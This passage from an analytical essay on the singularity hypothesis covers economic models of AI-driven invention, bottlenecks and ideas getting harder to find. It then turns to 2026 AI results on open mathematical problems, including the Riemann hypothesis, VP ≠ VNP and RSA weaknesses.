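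The example still fails if "intelligence" is replaced with "design ability" throughout, as the version with G and H allows. Turing's machine could not design anything, so its G was close to zero. It is also odd to call the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person small. Both objections seem to me decisive against the example, though not against the thesis.

Bostrom's argument has a similar weakness, according to Thorstad. Bostrom divides the design effort going into a system by the difficulty of improving it:

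rate of improvement = effort / difficulty

If the machine does its own designing, effort rises in proportion to its intelligence, I. With constant difficulty, intelligence then grows at a rate proportional to I, which is exponential growth. For intelligence to become infinite in a finite time, Bostrom supposes that difficulty falls as 1/I, which makes the rate proportional to I². He bases this on the claim that computer capacity doubled about every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that effort was far from constant, since it rose 18-fold, and that a chip's capacity is not its intelligence.

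Other philosophers have since defended parts of the hypothesis. A forum post, *rebooting the singularity*, announces a half-philosophical, half-empirical paper written with Tom Davidson of Forethought, which argues that people should take the idea more seriously than they recently have. The paper's version of the hypothesis is milder than Thorstad's, since it predicts rapid technological progress once AI can contribute to AI research, without specifying how intelligent the machines become. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* rates the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but argues that self-improvement could credibly change AI models' capabilities quickly, and by enough to matter for safety.

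Thorstad claims to have shown that defenders of a singularity have not met their burden of proof, not that a singularity is impossible. This is a fair criticism of Chalmers's 2010 article, which explains clearly what would have to be true of G but offers little evidence that anything meets those conditions.

### A definition or a replacement

One could turn the proposal into a definition by calling a machine smarter than human when it has more G than people do. This definition avoids Hanson's objection, because G is a particular capacity and not a name for everything good in a mind. It also avoids having to decide how much skill at chess should count relative to skill at conversation.

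But the definition would be incomplete, because Chalmers describes what G must do without establishing which capacity does it. Whether a capacity amplifies itself depends on the capacity, not on any one machine. A machine could have more G than any person and still not start runaway growth, if each later gain were half the previous one.

Chalmers also notes that a system far below the human level could begin the process if it could improve itself or design a better system, which could then do the same. He adds that people are the clearest example of something with this ability, and that nothing less intelligent may have it. If a less intelligent system with this ability did exist, it would set off an explosion, whereas a calculator never will, even though it is far better than we are at arithmetic.

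So the proposal is better understood as a replacement for "smarter than human" than as a definition of it. It asks how much better a machine's successor will be at a chosen capacity, not whether the machine has surpassed people. Programming is a natural capacity to try, but it is only part of the work of improving machines. A machine that programs better still needs chips to run on, and better chips require inventions that programming alone can't produce.

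## The inventing machine: better than people at new technology

Making better chips requires invention, as does most of the other work behind better machines. This suggests that in an argument for a singularity, "smarter than human" should mean better than people at inventing new technologies. This definition requires only the ability that Good's inference needs. It also explains why the calculator and the chess engine had so little effect, since neither can invent anything.

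### The argument for the proposal

No single author sets out the whole argument, but one can reconstruct it from several:

1. Technology advances when somebody invents something new and other people start using it.
2. At present, people do the inventing. Machines help, but every invention has to wait for a person at some point.
3. A machine that beats people at anything else leaves that wait in place, so progress continues at roughly the human pace.
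4. A machine that beats people at inventing removes the wait, so technology advances faster.
5. Inventing machines are themselves a technology. The machine can invent better ones, and the pace rises again.

Bostrom's remark that a superintelligence would be much better at inventing than we are covers step 4, and step 5 comes from Good. Holden Karnofsky states steps 2 and 3 most clearly in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, a blog post about which kind of AI could transform the world. Like others who have answered Felten's challenge, Karnofsky thinks that "innovation is ultimately bottlenecked by humans", whose numbers grow slowly, because computers still can't do everything it takes to have new ideas and to get themselves copied more efficiently.

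The economist Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers inverting matrices, a common step in statistics. Computers do this extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

Step 3 is a little too strong. ENIAC could not invent anything, but it let meteorologists forecast by a method they could not have used without it. A machine that removes one obstacle can speed up a field until the people in it reach the next obstacle.

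### Karnofsky's PASTA

Karnofsky calls this AI PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". It can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. It may be a single system or several working together.

PASTA differs from the proposal in two ways. It has to cover every activity, so a machine that produced brilliant ideas but needed people to run its experiments would not qualify. But it doesn't have to be better than people at any of them. Karnofsky thinks that "simply being as good as humans at making more PASTA systems" could cause explosive progress, because the systems could copy themselves and run at different speeds. More systems would produce more ideas, including ideas for making more systems.

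PASTA also requires less capability than most definitions of advanced AI. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, lists it alongside artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI usually means a system with at least human competence across a wide range of work, and the site calls superintelligence by far the highest bar. Karnofsky thinks PASTA would be enough for an explosive impact even if it fell short of AGI.

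To consider how people might build such a machine, Karnofsky imagines an AI learning to play a game called "Cause scientific and technological advancement". Its moves are downloading papers, designing experiments and planning factories, and a panel of people rates how much it speeds up progress. He calls this wildly impractical. Unlike with a chess game, people may need years to tell whether a research programme has succeeded. He thinks developers would more likely train separate AIs for separate roles, including some to judge the others' work and some to manage them.

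### The work that goes into an invention

The table divides inventing into six tasks and applies them to a cancer drug, mostly following an example in the economist Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). The last column is a rough judgment.

| Task | For a cancer drug | Would faster thinking speed it up? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | Picking a mutation that drives a cancer | Yes |
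| Having ideas | Working out how to disrupt the protein involved | Yes |
| Designing | Finding a potent compound with few side effects | Mostly |
| Building | Making the compound | Partly |
| Testing | Trying it on cells, then animals, then people | Only if fewer trials were needed |
| Getting adopted | Winning approval and persuading doctors to prescribe it | Hardly |

AI has already made one part of this work much faster. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts the shapes of proteins, and its makers won a Nobel Prize for it. But Benjamin Jones argues that AlphaFold has not greatly sped up drug development, because it does only a few of the steps.

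Progress has been uneven across both tasks and fields. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) describes AI as a strong aid to design and a subtler one for generating questions. It also contrasts biology, which has plenty of data for a machine to learn from, with physics, where observations that contradict current theory are scarce.

In the interviews reported in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), optimists and sceptics alike often expected machines to be worse at coming up with ideas than at carrying them out. Many said that machines lacked creativity. Two disagreed, saying that machines can easily produce many ideas and that the difficulty is telling the good ones from the bad.

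The two dissenters have a point. Suppose a machine produces a million ideas in an afternoon, one of them excellent, and an expert needs an hour to assess each. Checking them all would take one expert about 500 working years. The machine would be far better than people at having ideas, but nobody would get an invention out of it. So "better at inventing" has to refer to the whole process, or at least to enough of it that people can do the rest without delaying it.

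### Quality, speed, number and cost

A machine could be better than a human inventor by having better ideas, having them faster, being available in greater numbers or costing less, and some of these advantages are worth more than others.

Suppose a laboratory's budget pays for 100 human inventors. If it spent that budget on machines that are twice as good as a person but cost ten times as much, it could buy only 10. They would do the work of 20 people, so the laboratory's output would fall by four-fifths. The same budget would buy 10,000 machines that are exactly as good as a person and cost a hundredth as much, which would make its workforce 100 times as large.

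Benjamin Jones compares machines and people by what they produce per dollar:

cost advantage = (machine's output / machine's cost) ÷ (person's output / person's cost)

The expensive machine has a cost advantage of 2/10, or 0.2, and the cheap one has 1/0.01, or 100. In Jones's model, people use a machine for a task only if its advantage is at least 1.

As with the hypothetical machine that costs $10 billion a year, the comparison doesn't work if the expensive machines could make discoveries that people never would, because the human output of such discoveries is zero.

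### The idea production function

Ten thousand inventors will not have 100 times as many useful ideas as 100 inventors, since many of them will have the same ideas. Economists describe this with an idea production function, which gives the rate of new ideas from the number of researchers and the stock of ideas already found. A common version is

g = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

- g is the growth rate of technology, such as 0.01 for 1% a year.
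- S is the number of researchers, or of machines that do the same work.
- A is the level of technology. Economists often measure it by total factor productivity, roughly how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and equipment.
- α (alpha) is a constant that reflects how productive researchers are.
- λ (lambda) describes how well extra researchers add up. At 1, twice as many researchers have twice as many useful ideas. Below 1, they partly duplicate one another's work, which economists call stepping on toes.
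- β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances, which economists call fishing out.

If λ is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in researchers multiplies the rate of new ideas by 100^0.5, or 10, so the 10,000 cheap machines would let the laboratory produce ideas ten times as fast as before. With λ at 0.75, the value in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), it would produce them about 32 times as fast.

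The loss occurs because duplicate ideas add nothing. As the economist Phil Trammell points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), a second robot is as useful as the first, but a second copy of the same blueprint is useless. Machines may be especially prone to duplicating ideas because copies of one AI model tend to think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

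Greater speed does not have this problem. If the original 100 inventors and all their experiments ran 100 times as fast, they would have 100 times as many ideas each year whatever the value of λ, because they could still learn from one result before starting the next experiment. When λ is 0.5, a hundredfold gain in speed would therefore produce ten times as many ideas as a hundredfold gain in numbers, but only if the experiments sped up too.

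### Whether the machine has to be better than people

The laboratory example counts against the proposal as a necessary condition, because ten thousand machines of only human ability would speed up invention, and so would ten thousand slightly worse ones. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly says that it would take a strong assumption to expect hundreds of thousands or millions of artificial researchers to have a negligible effect on AI research.

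*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* supposes that AI's total research effort first matches that of all human researchers, then grows fivefold every year for a decade. With λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, technology ends the decade at about 50 times its starting level, an advance that would take more than 300 years at the usual pace. The calculation counts "effective researchers", so the result is the same whether the growth comes from cleverer machines or just more of them.

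Some economists argue that economic growth could explode even if AI did no inventing. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considers AI that can flexibly replace human workers. People can't increase the number of human workers just by spending more money, but they could buy more machine workers, then use the extra output to buy still more. Trammell and Korinek, in a review of such models, likewise find that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate, whereas automating research and development alone might not.

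This is not a counterexample to the proposal, because output can grow without technology improving. If every robot factory built a copy of itself each year, the number of factories would keep doubling without anyone inventing anything. In Vinge's terms, the result would be a glut of riches, not a singularity. But a richer economy can pay for more research, so growth in output and growth in technology are likely to go together.

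The proposal works only if "better than people at inventing" describes the machines as a group, relative to their cost. The 10,000 cheap machines meet this standard, unlike the 10 expensive ones.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Even then, more inventing does not guarantee faster progress. The number of researchers has already increased greatly, and technological progress did not speed up.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divided the growth rate of US productivity in each decade by the number of researchers to measure growth per researcher. From the 1930s to the 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold, or 4.3% a year, but growth did not rise with it. By the 2000s, each unit of research effort produced a 41st as much growth as in the 1930s, an average fall of 5.1% a year. At that rate, a country has to double its research effort every 13 years to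 keep growing at the same pace, as The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports.

The measure is rough. Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by dividing investment in intellectual property by the earnings of highly educated men, and this investment includes some spending on music, books and films. They did not count research in other countries. But only an enormous error could cancel out a 41-fold fall.

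"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also reports that research productivity has fallen across the whole economy. This answers the objection that people keep inventing new technologies as old ones become harder to improve, as electric power followed steam. If that were enough, research productivity would hold steady overall even while it declined within each technology. It also fell by about 5% a year for seed yields and 6.8% a year for computer chips, and it fell in more than 85% of the companies in the sample.

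Another objection is that the same progress looks different on different scales, as with Elo ratings. An essay published by the OECD uses American corn as an example. Between 1980 and 2008, corn research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year. That was 1.5% of the yield at the start but only 1% by the end, so ideas seem to have become harder to find if growth is measured in percentages, but not if it is measured in bushels.

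But the choice of scale makes little difference to the singularity argument. Even when progress is counted in bushels, a constant number of researchers produced steady gains, not accelerating ones. On either scale, yields would have risen faster and faster only if something had kept adding to the research.

### One jump or continued acceleration

Suppose somebody builds a very cheap inventing machine that is as good as a person but can't help make better or cheaper inventing machines, perhaps because it only invents medicines and pumps. The number of inventors rises a hundredfold and then stays there.

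If λ is 0.5 and β is 2, technology grows by 1% a year when the number of researchers grows by 4%, which fits the history fairly well. With these values, the hundredfold increase raises the growth rate from 1% to 10%. It would stay there if ideas never got harder to find, but each 1% advance in technology lowers the growth rate by about 2% of its value, and no more inventors arrive to make up for it.

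The middle column of the table shows the result. The last column shows what happens if each 1% advance in technology also brings 6% more inventors.

| Years after the jump | Growth if ideas never got harder | Growth if ideas get harder | Growth if ideas get harder but inventors multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 10% | 5.0% | 20% |
| 8 | 10% | 3.8% | 50% |

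Without new inventors, growth falls back to 1% after 45 years. By then technology is at 3.2 times its starting level, a gain that would have taken about 115 years at the old pace. That would be a remarkable period to live through, but growth speeds up only once, when the machines arrive, and slows from then on.

If the number of inventors does grow, then with these values progress accelerates only when each 1% advance in technology adds more than 4% to their number. At exactly 4%, the added inventors just offset the growing difficulty, and below that the result is a jump that fades. Tadepalli's threshold is of the same kind, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) expresses this kind of threshold as a single number, the returns to research effort, which must be greater than 1 for progress to accelerate.

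Technological growth can keep accelerating only if the number of inventors grows at an ever faster rate. In a calculation from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the number of inventors grows at a fixed rate, fivefold every year. Technology's growth rate rises at first, but after about five years it is close to a limit of about 65% a year, where the increasing difficulty of finding ideas offsets the increasing number of inventors.

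So the proposal passes the consequence test more easily than the feedback test. A machine that invents better than people speeds up technology almost by definition, but to speed it up again, the machine has to be good at inventing things that lead to more or better inventors.

New technology includes more than AI design. A machine that invented only cheaper solar panels might make inventing machines cheaper to run, so people could afford more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two such feedback loops, neither of which requires a machine that redesigns itself. In the first, progress in each field of research helps the others. In the second, new technology makes the economy richer, and some of the extra money goes to research. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding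 ideas.

### Experiments that have to wait their turn

The idea production function implausibly implies that enough researchers could produce ideas at any pace. With λ at 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers, and multiplying it by a million takes a trillion times as many.

Trammell's example of a robot factory shows why this can't be right. However many engineers join the team, they will not double the factory's output in the next ten minutes. They have to think of an improvement, put it in place and see whether it works, probably several times. With today's tools, only a limited number of people can usefully work on the problem at once.

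Better tools raise the limit. An accurate simulation of the factory would let engineers test many changes at the same time instead of one after another. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology and argues that the effect of automating research depends on how quickly they improve:

- If they improve as fast as the number of researchers grows, the limit never matters.
- If they improve more slowly than that, but still faster than technology in general, an explosion happens later than the usual models predict.
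- If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Nobody has measured which case applies to AI research. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and a fixed amount of time, to find the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat others' work.

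Machines should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can share notes and code without years of training. Trammell expects this to produce a large but one-time gain when machines take over from human researchers.

### How much a perfect machine could do

Other economists model research as a set of tasks that all have to get done. In Benjamin Jones's version, a laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines as efficiently as it can. It can spend money saved on one task on the others, whereas the bottleneck formula for the calculator assumed that each task always gets the same resources.

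How much this helps depends on how badly the slowest tasks hold up the rest. For a typical field, Jones uses a value that leads to a simple rule. If AI became infinitely good at some of the tasks, the most that research could speed up is

1 / h²

where h is the share of the budget that currently goes on all the other tasks. The square comes from two equal gains. About a third of research spending in rich countries goes on equipment, buildings and materials, and the rest on people. If the non-human third became infinitely productive, its tasks would stop taking up any time, which makes research 1.5 times as fast. Its share of the budget would also become available for human researchers, so the laboratory could hire 1.5 times as many. Together, these make research 2.25 times as fast.

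| What AI does infinitely well | Budget share of other tasks (h) | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Half the work that equipment and materials do now | 5/6 | 1.44 times |
| All of that work | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
| All of it, and 25% of researchers' tasks | 1/2 | 4 times |
| All of it, and 50% of researchers' tasks | 1/3 | 9 times |
| All of it, and 90% of researchers' tasks | 1/15 | 225 times |

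In this model, a machine that does a quarter of a researcher's job brilliantly speeds up research less than one that does most of the job competently. To make research ten times as fast, AI must take over at least about half of researchers' tasks, however well it does them. If it takes over 60%, machines must also become about 100 times as productive as they are now. If it takes over 80%, they need to become only ten times as productive.

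Breadth alone is not enough either. If machines took over every task but were only just cheap enough to be worth using, research would go no faster. If they kept the roughly fourfold cost advantage that Jones assumes for the tasks they already do, research would go 2.25 times as fast.

Jones bases his claim that bottlenecks are this severe on an earlier study, which found them in all of the hundreds of scientific and technical fields it examined. That study looked at teams of people with different abilities, but not at teams that included machines. He also points out that computers have made some of an economist's calculations enormously faster without speeding up economics to match, and the calculator had a similar effect on invention.

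The list of tasks in the model is also fixed, but inventors can change the list, as weather forecasters did once they had ENIAC. A machine that was very good at inventing might, for example, find a way to avoid animal trials instead of waiting for them. Jones's limits are therefore more convincing for the first few years after such a machine arrives than for the long run.

### Weak links in the whole economy

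Inventions in one field may also have to wait for progress in another. Benjamin Jones describes a double bottleneck, in which a field's slowest tasks mainly set its rate of progress, and the slowest fields mainly set the growth rate of the whole economy.

In a 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. As *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises the result, growth could in principle become infinite but is in fact limited by whatever is hard to improve. The exception is an economy in which AI does all the work of producing goods and ideas, where growth can explode.

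Charles Jones has since worked out what this might mean in practice. He starts from the fact that the US economy kept growing at about 2% a year while computers became roughly 100 million times more powerful (Conversable Economist, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least*, 2026).

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, explain this by "weak links", tasks that hold back everything else because the economy can't do without them. They estimate that American businesses would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth since 1950 if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks. They also calculate that if AI did half of all paid human work infinitely well, total output would rise by only 18%.

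Jones and Tonetti then simulate two futures in which automation speeds up research as well as production. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

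These dates depend on how fast machines have been taking over tasks, which is hard to measure. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to judge which tasks machines had taken over in each industry and when, a measurement they call "heroic". They estimate that machines have improved faster than workers by at least 3.6 percentage points a year across private business. If ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate was twice the true rate, that figure drops to 0.1. The slow scenario uses the 3.6 figure, so its dates are little more than an illustration.

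Davidson and colleagues reach a very different forecast from similar assumptions. In their simulation, fully automating software research and just 5% of the research in other fields produces a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, says that forecasts of slow and fast growth differ largely because economists take weak links so seriously. Yet explosive growth is possible in both of these models, which differ in how long the weak links last. We can't tell from economic history which is right, because no earlier machine could take over most of a researcher's work.

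The answer may also vary between fields. Benjamin Jones expects AI to make only a modest difference where experiments are a large part of the work, as in drug development and particle physics. In pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, he thinks a superintelligence could speed up progress enormously.

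## The AI systems that solved open problems in mathematics

Pure mathematics is one of the fields that Benjamin Jones expected AI to speed up most. In 2026, AI systems began solving famous mathematical problems much faster than people ever had.

Calculators also beat people at arithmetic, but they did not set off a singularity, because they supply no ideas. The same may be true of the systems of 2026 if they are just very powerful calculators. If they make discoveries, machines already have something close to the ability to invent in at least one field.

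### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

In early December 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, by AI systems or by people with a lot of help from them. The previous record for a year was four, and fewer than 32 were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The new rate, equivalent to 64 a year, is 16 times the old record and more than 60 times the earlier average.

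The ranking shows which problems mathematicians write about, and these may not be the ones with the most useful solutions. At most 68 of the problems on the list are still open, so at that pace of 64 a year they would run out in little more than a year.

Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This is evidence against the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. One might suspect this because many conjectures say that something is always true, and a computer can sometimes refute them by trying candidates one after another until it finds an exception, whereas a proof usually has to cover infinitely many cases.

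*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports almost the same share, 78 out of 372, for the results OpenAI released on 6 October. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 open problems, and the model fully solved about 234 and settled special cases of another 100 or so. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly value at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost the same, the total was between $400,000 and $4 million. That would pay a mathematician earning $150,000 a year for 3 to 27 years, and no mathematician solves open problems at anything like that rate.

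Even finding a counterexample can take more than a search. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Tim Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, said the model had used "highly non-trivial mathematics" that people had developed.

### The Riemann hypothesis

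The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how prime numbers are spread out. Primes get rarer among larger numbers, and a standard formula estimates how many there are below any given number. Below a trillion there are about 37.6 billion primes, and the estimate is too high by only about 38,000. If the hypothesis is true, the error stays small, growing not much faster than the square root of the number. Mathematicians usually state the hypothesis as the claim that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every point where the Riemann zeta function equals zero lies on a single line.

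Anthropic reports that a staff member challenged an unreleased version of Claude, its AI model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude's first attempt failed, but it made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, and Claude raised this figure to 67.2%.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, spent months working on the problem with Claude and released a proof on 20 November 2026. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so he released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, instead of an ordinary paper. Five days later, a team at Anthropic released a version with 76,000 lines.

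Alpöge's expertise seems to have mattered. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a contrast between these months of guided work and OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. But Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

Eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-generated proof in Lean:

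1. Does the formal statement mean the same as the original problem?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the program that checks the steps?

For the Riemann hypothesis, the first question was easy because Lean's shared library, Mathlib, already contained a formal statement of it. Andrew Sutherland of MIT and others compiled the code themselves. The Lean and Mathlib communities then took one day to confirm with two separate tools that the code proved Mathlib's statement and to run it through several independently written checkers.

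A Lean check covers only the Lean code, not any written proof that comes with it. Torres cites a paper showing that the Lean proof of another OpenAI result, on the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow, does not match the written proof.

### VP ≠ VNP

VP ≠ VNP is a statement about the limits of fast calculation. For a two-by-two table of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables have more products, but the permanent still differs from the determinant only in having no minus signs.

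This small difference greatly changes the amount of work. For a 30-by-30 table, each sum has about 2.7 × 10³² products. A well-known shortcut finds the determinant with about 9,000 multiplications, but the best general method for the permanent needs about 30 billion. Since the late 1970s, researchers had suspected that the permanent has no shortcut as good as the determinant's. VP ≠ VNP confirms this, because it means the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

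The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reported in the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs on 23 November 2026, both with versions in Lean. Another complexity theorist, Lance Fortnow, called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". It is less clear than with the Riemann hypothesis how much people guided the work. But two companies had proofs on the same day, which suggests that neither result was a lucky accident.

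### Telling discovery from calculation

In a calculation, the machine only carries out steps that someone has already worked out to settle the question, whereas a discovery includes finding the steps. This distinction is more useful than the broad sense of "calculation", which covers everything a computer does because all of it consists of simple operations on numbers.

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer for the calculations in their proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Building on a century of earlier work, they showed that every map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. Their computer spent more than 1,000 hours checking that none of these could appear in a smallest map that needed five colours. They did not know that every check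 would succeed, but they knew that the theorem would follow if they all did.

Three observable facts can help separate the two: who chose the problem, who supplied the method, and whether new concepts appeared. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) uses a similar list to decide how much credit a human author deserves after subtracting everything that standard AI tools could have done. The list includes choosing the problem, making a decisive observation and creating concepts.

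The table applies the marks to four cases. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs, a scoring rule picks the best ones, and the model tries to improve them.

| | Who chose the problem? | Who supplied the method? | Any new concepts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem, 1976 | People | People | None from the computer |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | People | People set up the search, and the system found the constructions | No clear case |
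| OpenAI's October results, 2026 | People | Mostly the model, using published techniques | New uses of old ideas |
| Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | People | Alpöge and Claude together | Too early to tell |

AlphaEvolve is a borderline case. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried it on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36, and did worse on eight. Nobody had told it what the improved solutions would look like, but people had designed the search and the scoring that led to them.

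Every system in the table fails the first mark. OpenAI supplied the list of 4,000 problems, and the Riemann hypothesis had been famous for more than a century. Failing this mark doesn't by itself make a system a calculator. Andrew Wiles did not think up Fermat's Last Theorem, and few would call his proof mere calculation. The gap matters more for an inventing machine, because somebody has to decide what is worth inventing. A machine that was cheap enough to run could partly avoid that decision by trying thousands of problems and seeing which it can solve, as OpenAI's model did.

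The 2026 results differ most from the four-colour proof on the second mark. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of replacing a geometric shape with a related object from a distant branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model used the trick to solve two problems that Sauer says "could not be farther apart". Sauer had invented the trick, but the model found these new uses for it. He says human mathematicians also rely on a few tricks that they apply again and again.

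Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the October results. Outsiders can't check how much the prompts helped in the other cases.

New concepts are the hardest criterion to judge. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying in March that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because a solution should require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. So far, Alpöge's proof looks more like a new connection. One early step derives from an argument Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler version of the problem, and the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the whole proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. The proof may also contain new concepts, but mathematicians usually recognise a concept as important only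 after it has helped with other problems, which could take years.

On this evidence, the systems find methods that nobody gave them, although they do not yet choose their own problems and may not have produced any major new concepts. An engineer with the same strengths and weaknesses could still invent a great deal if given a list of things to work on.

### Whether theorems speed up technology

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) said he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One of them is a faster method for computing the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies and is used in devices such as phones and medical scanners. For a signal with a billion data points, the new method would save less than a billionth of the steps, even if it had no extra overhead.

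The proof of the Riemann hypothesis changes little in practice because most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis. For example, software that creates encryption keys has to test whether large numbers are prime. In 1976, Gary Miller found a fast test that is always right if a general form of the hypothesis is true. Programmers already use a randomised version whose chance of error is negligible, so the proof gives them no reason to change it. The proof that VP ≠ VNP is even less likely to lead directly to a product, since it rules out a shortcut that nobody had found.

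Aaronson thinks that people who dwell on the lack of immediate uses misunderstand how mathematics helps. If mathematicians came to understand the new ideas in all 372 results, they could use them for many other things, some of them practical. This has often happened before, but usually slowly. In 1917, Johann Radon worked out how to reconstruct an object from measurements taken along lines through it, which is the mathematics behind CT scanning. The first CT scan of a patient was in 1971, after suitable computers became available. Allan Cormack, who shared a Nobel Prize for the scanner, had rediscovered much of the mathematics without knowing of Radon's work.

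So superiority in mathematics alone passes the consequence test only weakly. It removes one obstacle, but many inventions were waiting for something else.

Mathematics also has the unusual advantage that checking an answer can be very quick. In July 2026, an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939, on a Sunday afternoon, and according to Fortune (2026), the result had been verified by the next morning. A new cancer drug must go through years of trials, however quickly somebody thought of it. Suppose that thinking takes up 95% of the time in mathematics and 30% in some laboratory science. By the bottleneck formula, a machine that thought infinitely fast would make mathematics 20 times as fast and the laboratory science only 1.4 times as fast. A similar machine could therefore transform mathematics while most technology advanced at close to its old pace.

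### The weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA

Cryptography is closer to technology, because a mathematical idea can become a working tool once somebody writes the software. RSA, a widely used system for encryption and digital signatures, relies on the difficulty of factoring. Each user publishes a number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can find those primes can break the key. In a 1024-bit key, the published number has about 309 digits.

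In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA keys within weeks. Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* reports that one gets around older protections on digital signatures and the other concerns factoring keys in bulk.

By these criteria, the result looks like a collaboration, because the agents found something new but experts guided them. It has more practical consequences than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would, since it affects whether real systems are secure. But it makes an old technology less useful and does not supply a new one. For more than a decade, standards bodies had been telling people to stop using 1024-bit keys, so the main effect may be to hurry those who still use them. They will have to find and replace the old keys,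 some of which are in devices that are hard to update.

The case suggests that if machines speed up invention before they can run laboratories, they will probably do so in software. A new attack, a better compression method or a more efficient algorithm needs no factory or clinical trial.

### Proofs that nobody understands

Some mathematicians and computer scientists doubt that results like these add much to mathematics, let alone to technology. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) describes OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts as industrial pollution. In 1979, DeMillo, Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which mathematicians read it, criticise it, generalise it and use it. That process depends on human attention, which is scarce. DeMillo and Lipton expect releases this large to leave mathematicians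 unable to separate the valuable results from the noise.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object to the Riemann result in particular, arguing that a proof should be something people can share and understand, which millions of lines of code are not. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with a similar idea from the mathematician Bill Thurston, that mathematics produces understanding and not just theorems. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, reports that Buzzard, who takes computer-checked proofs very seriously, admitted soon after the announcement that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

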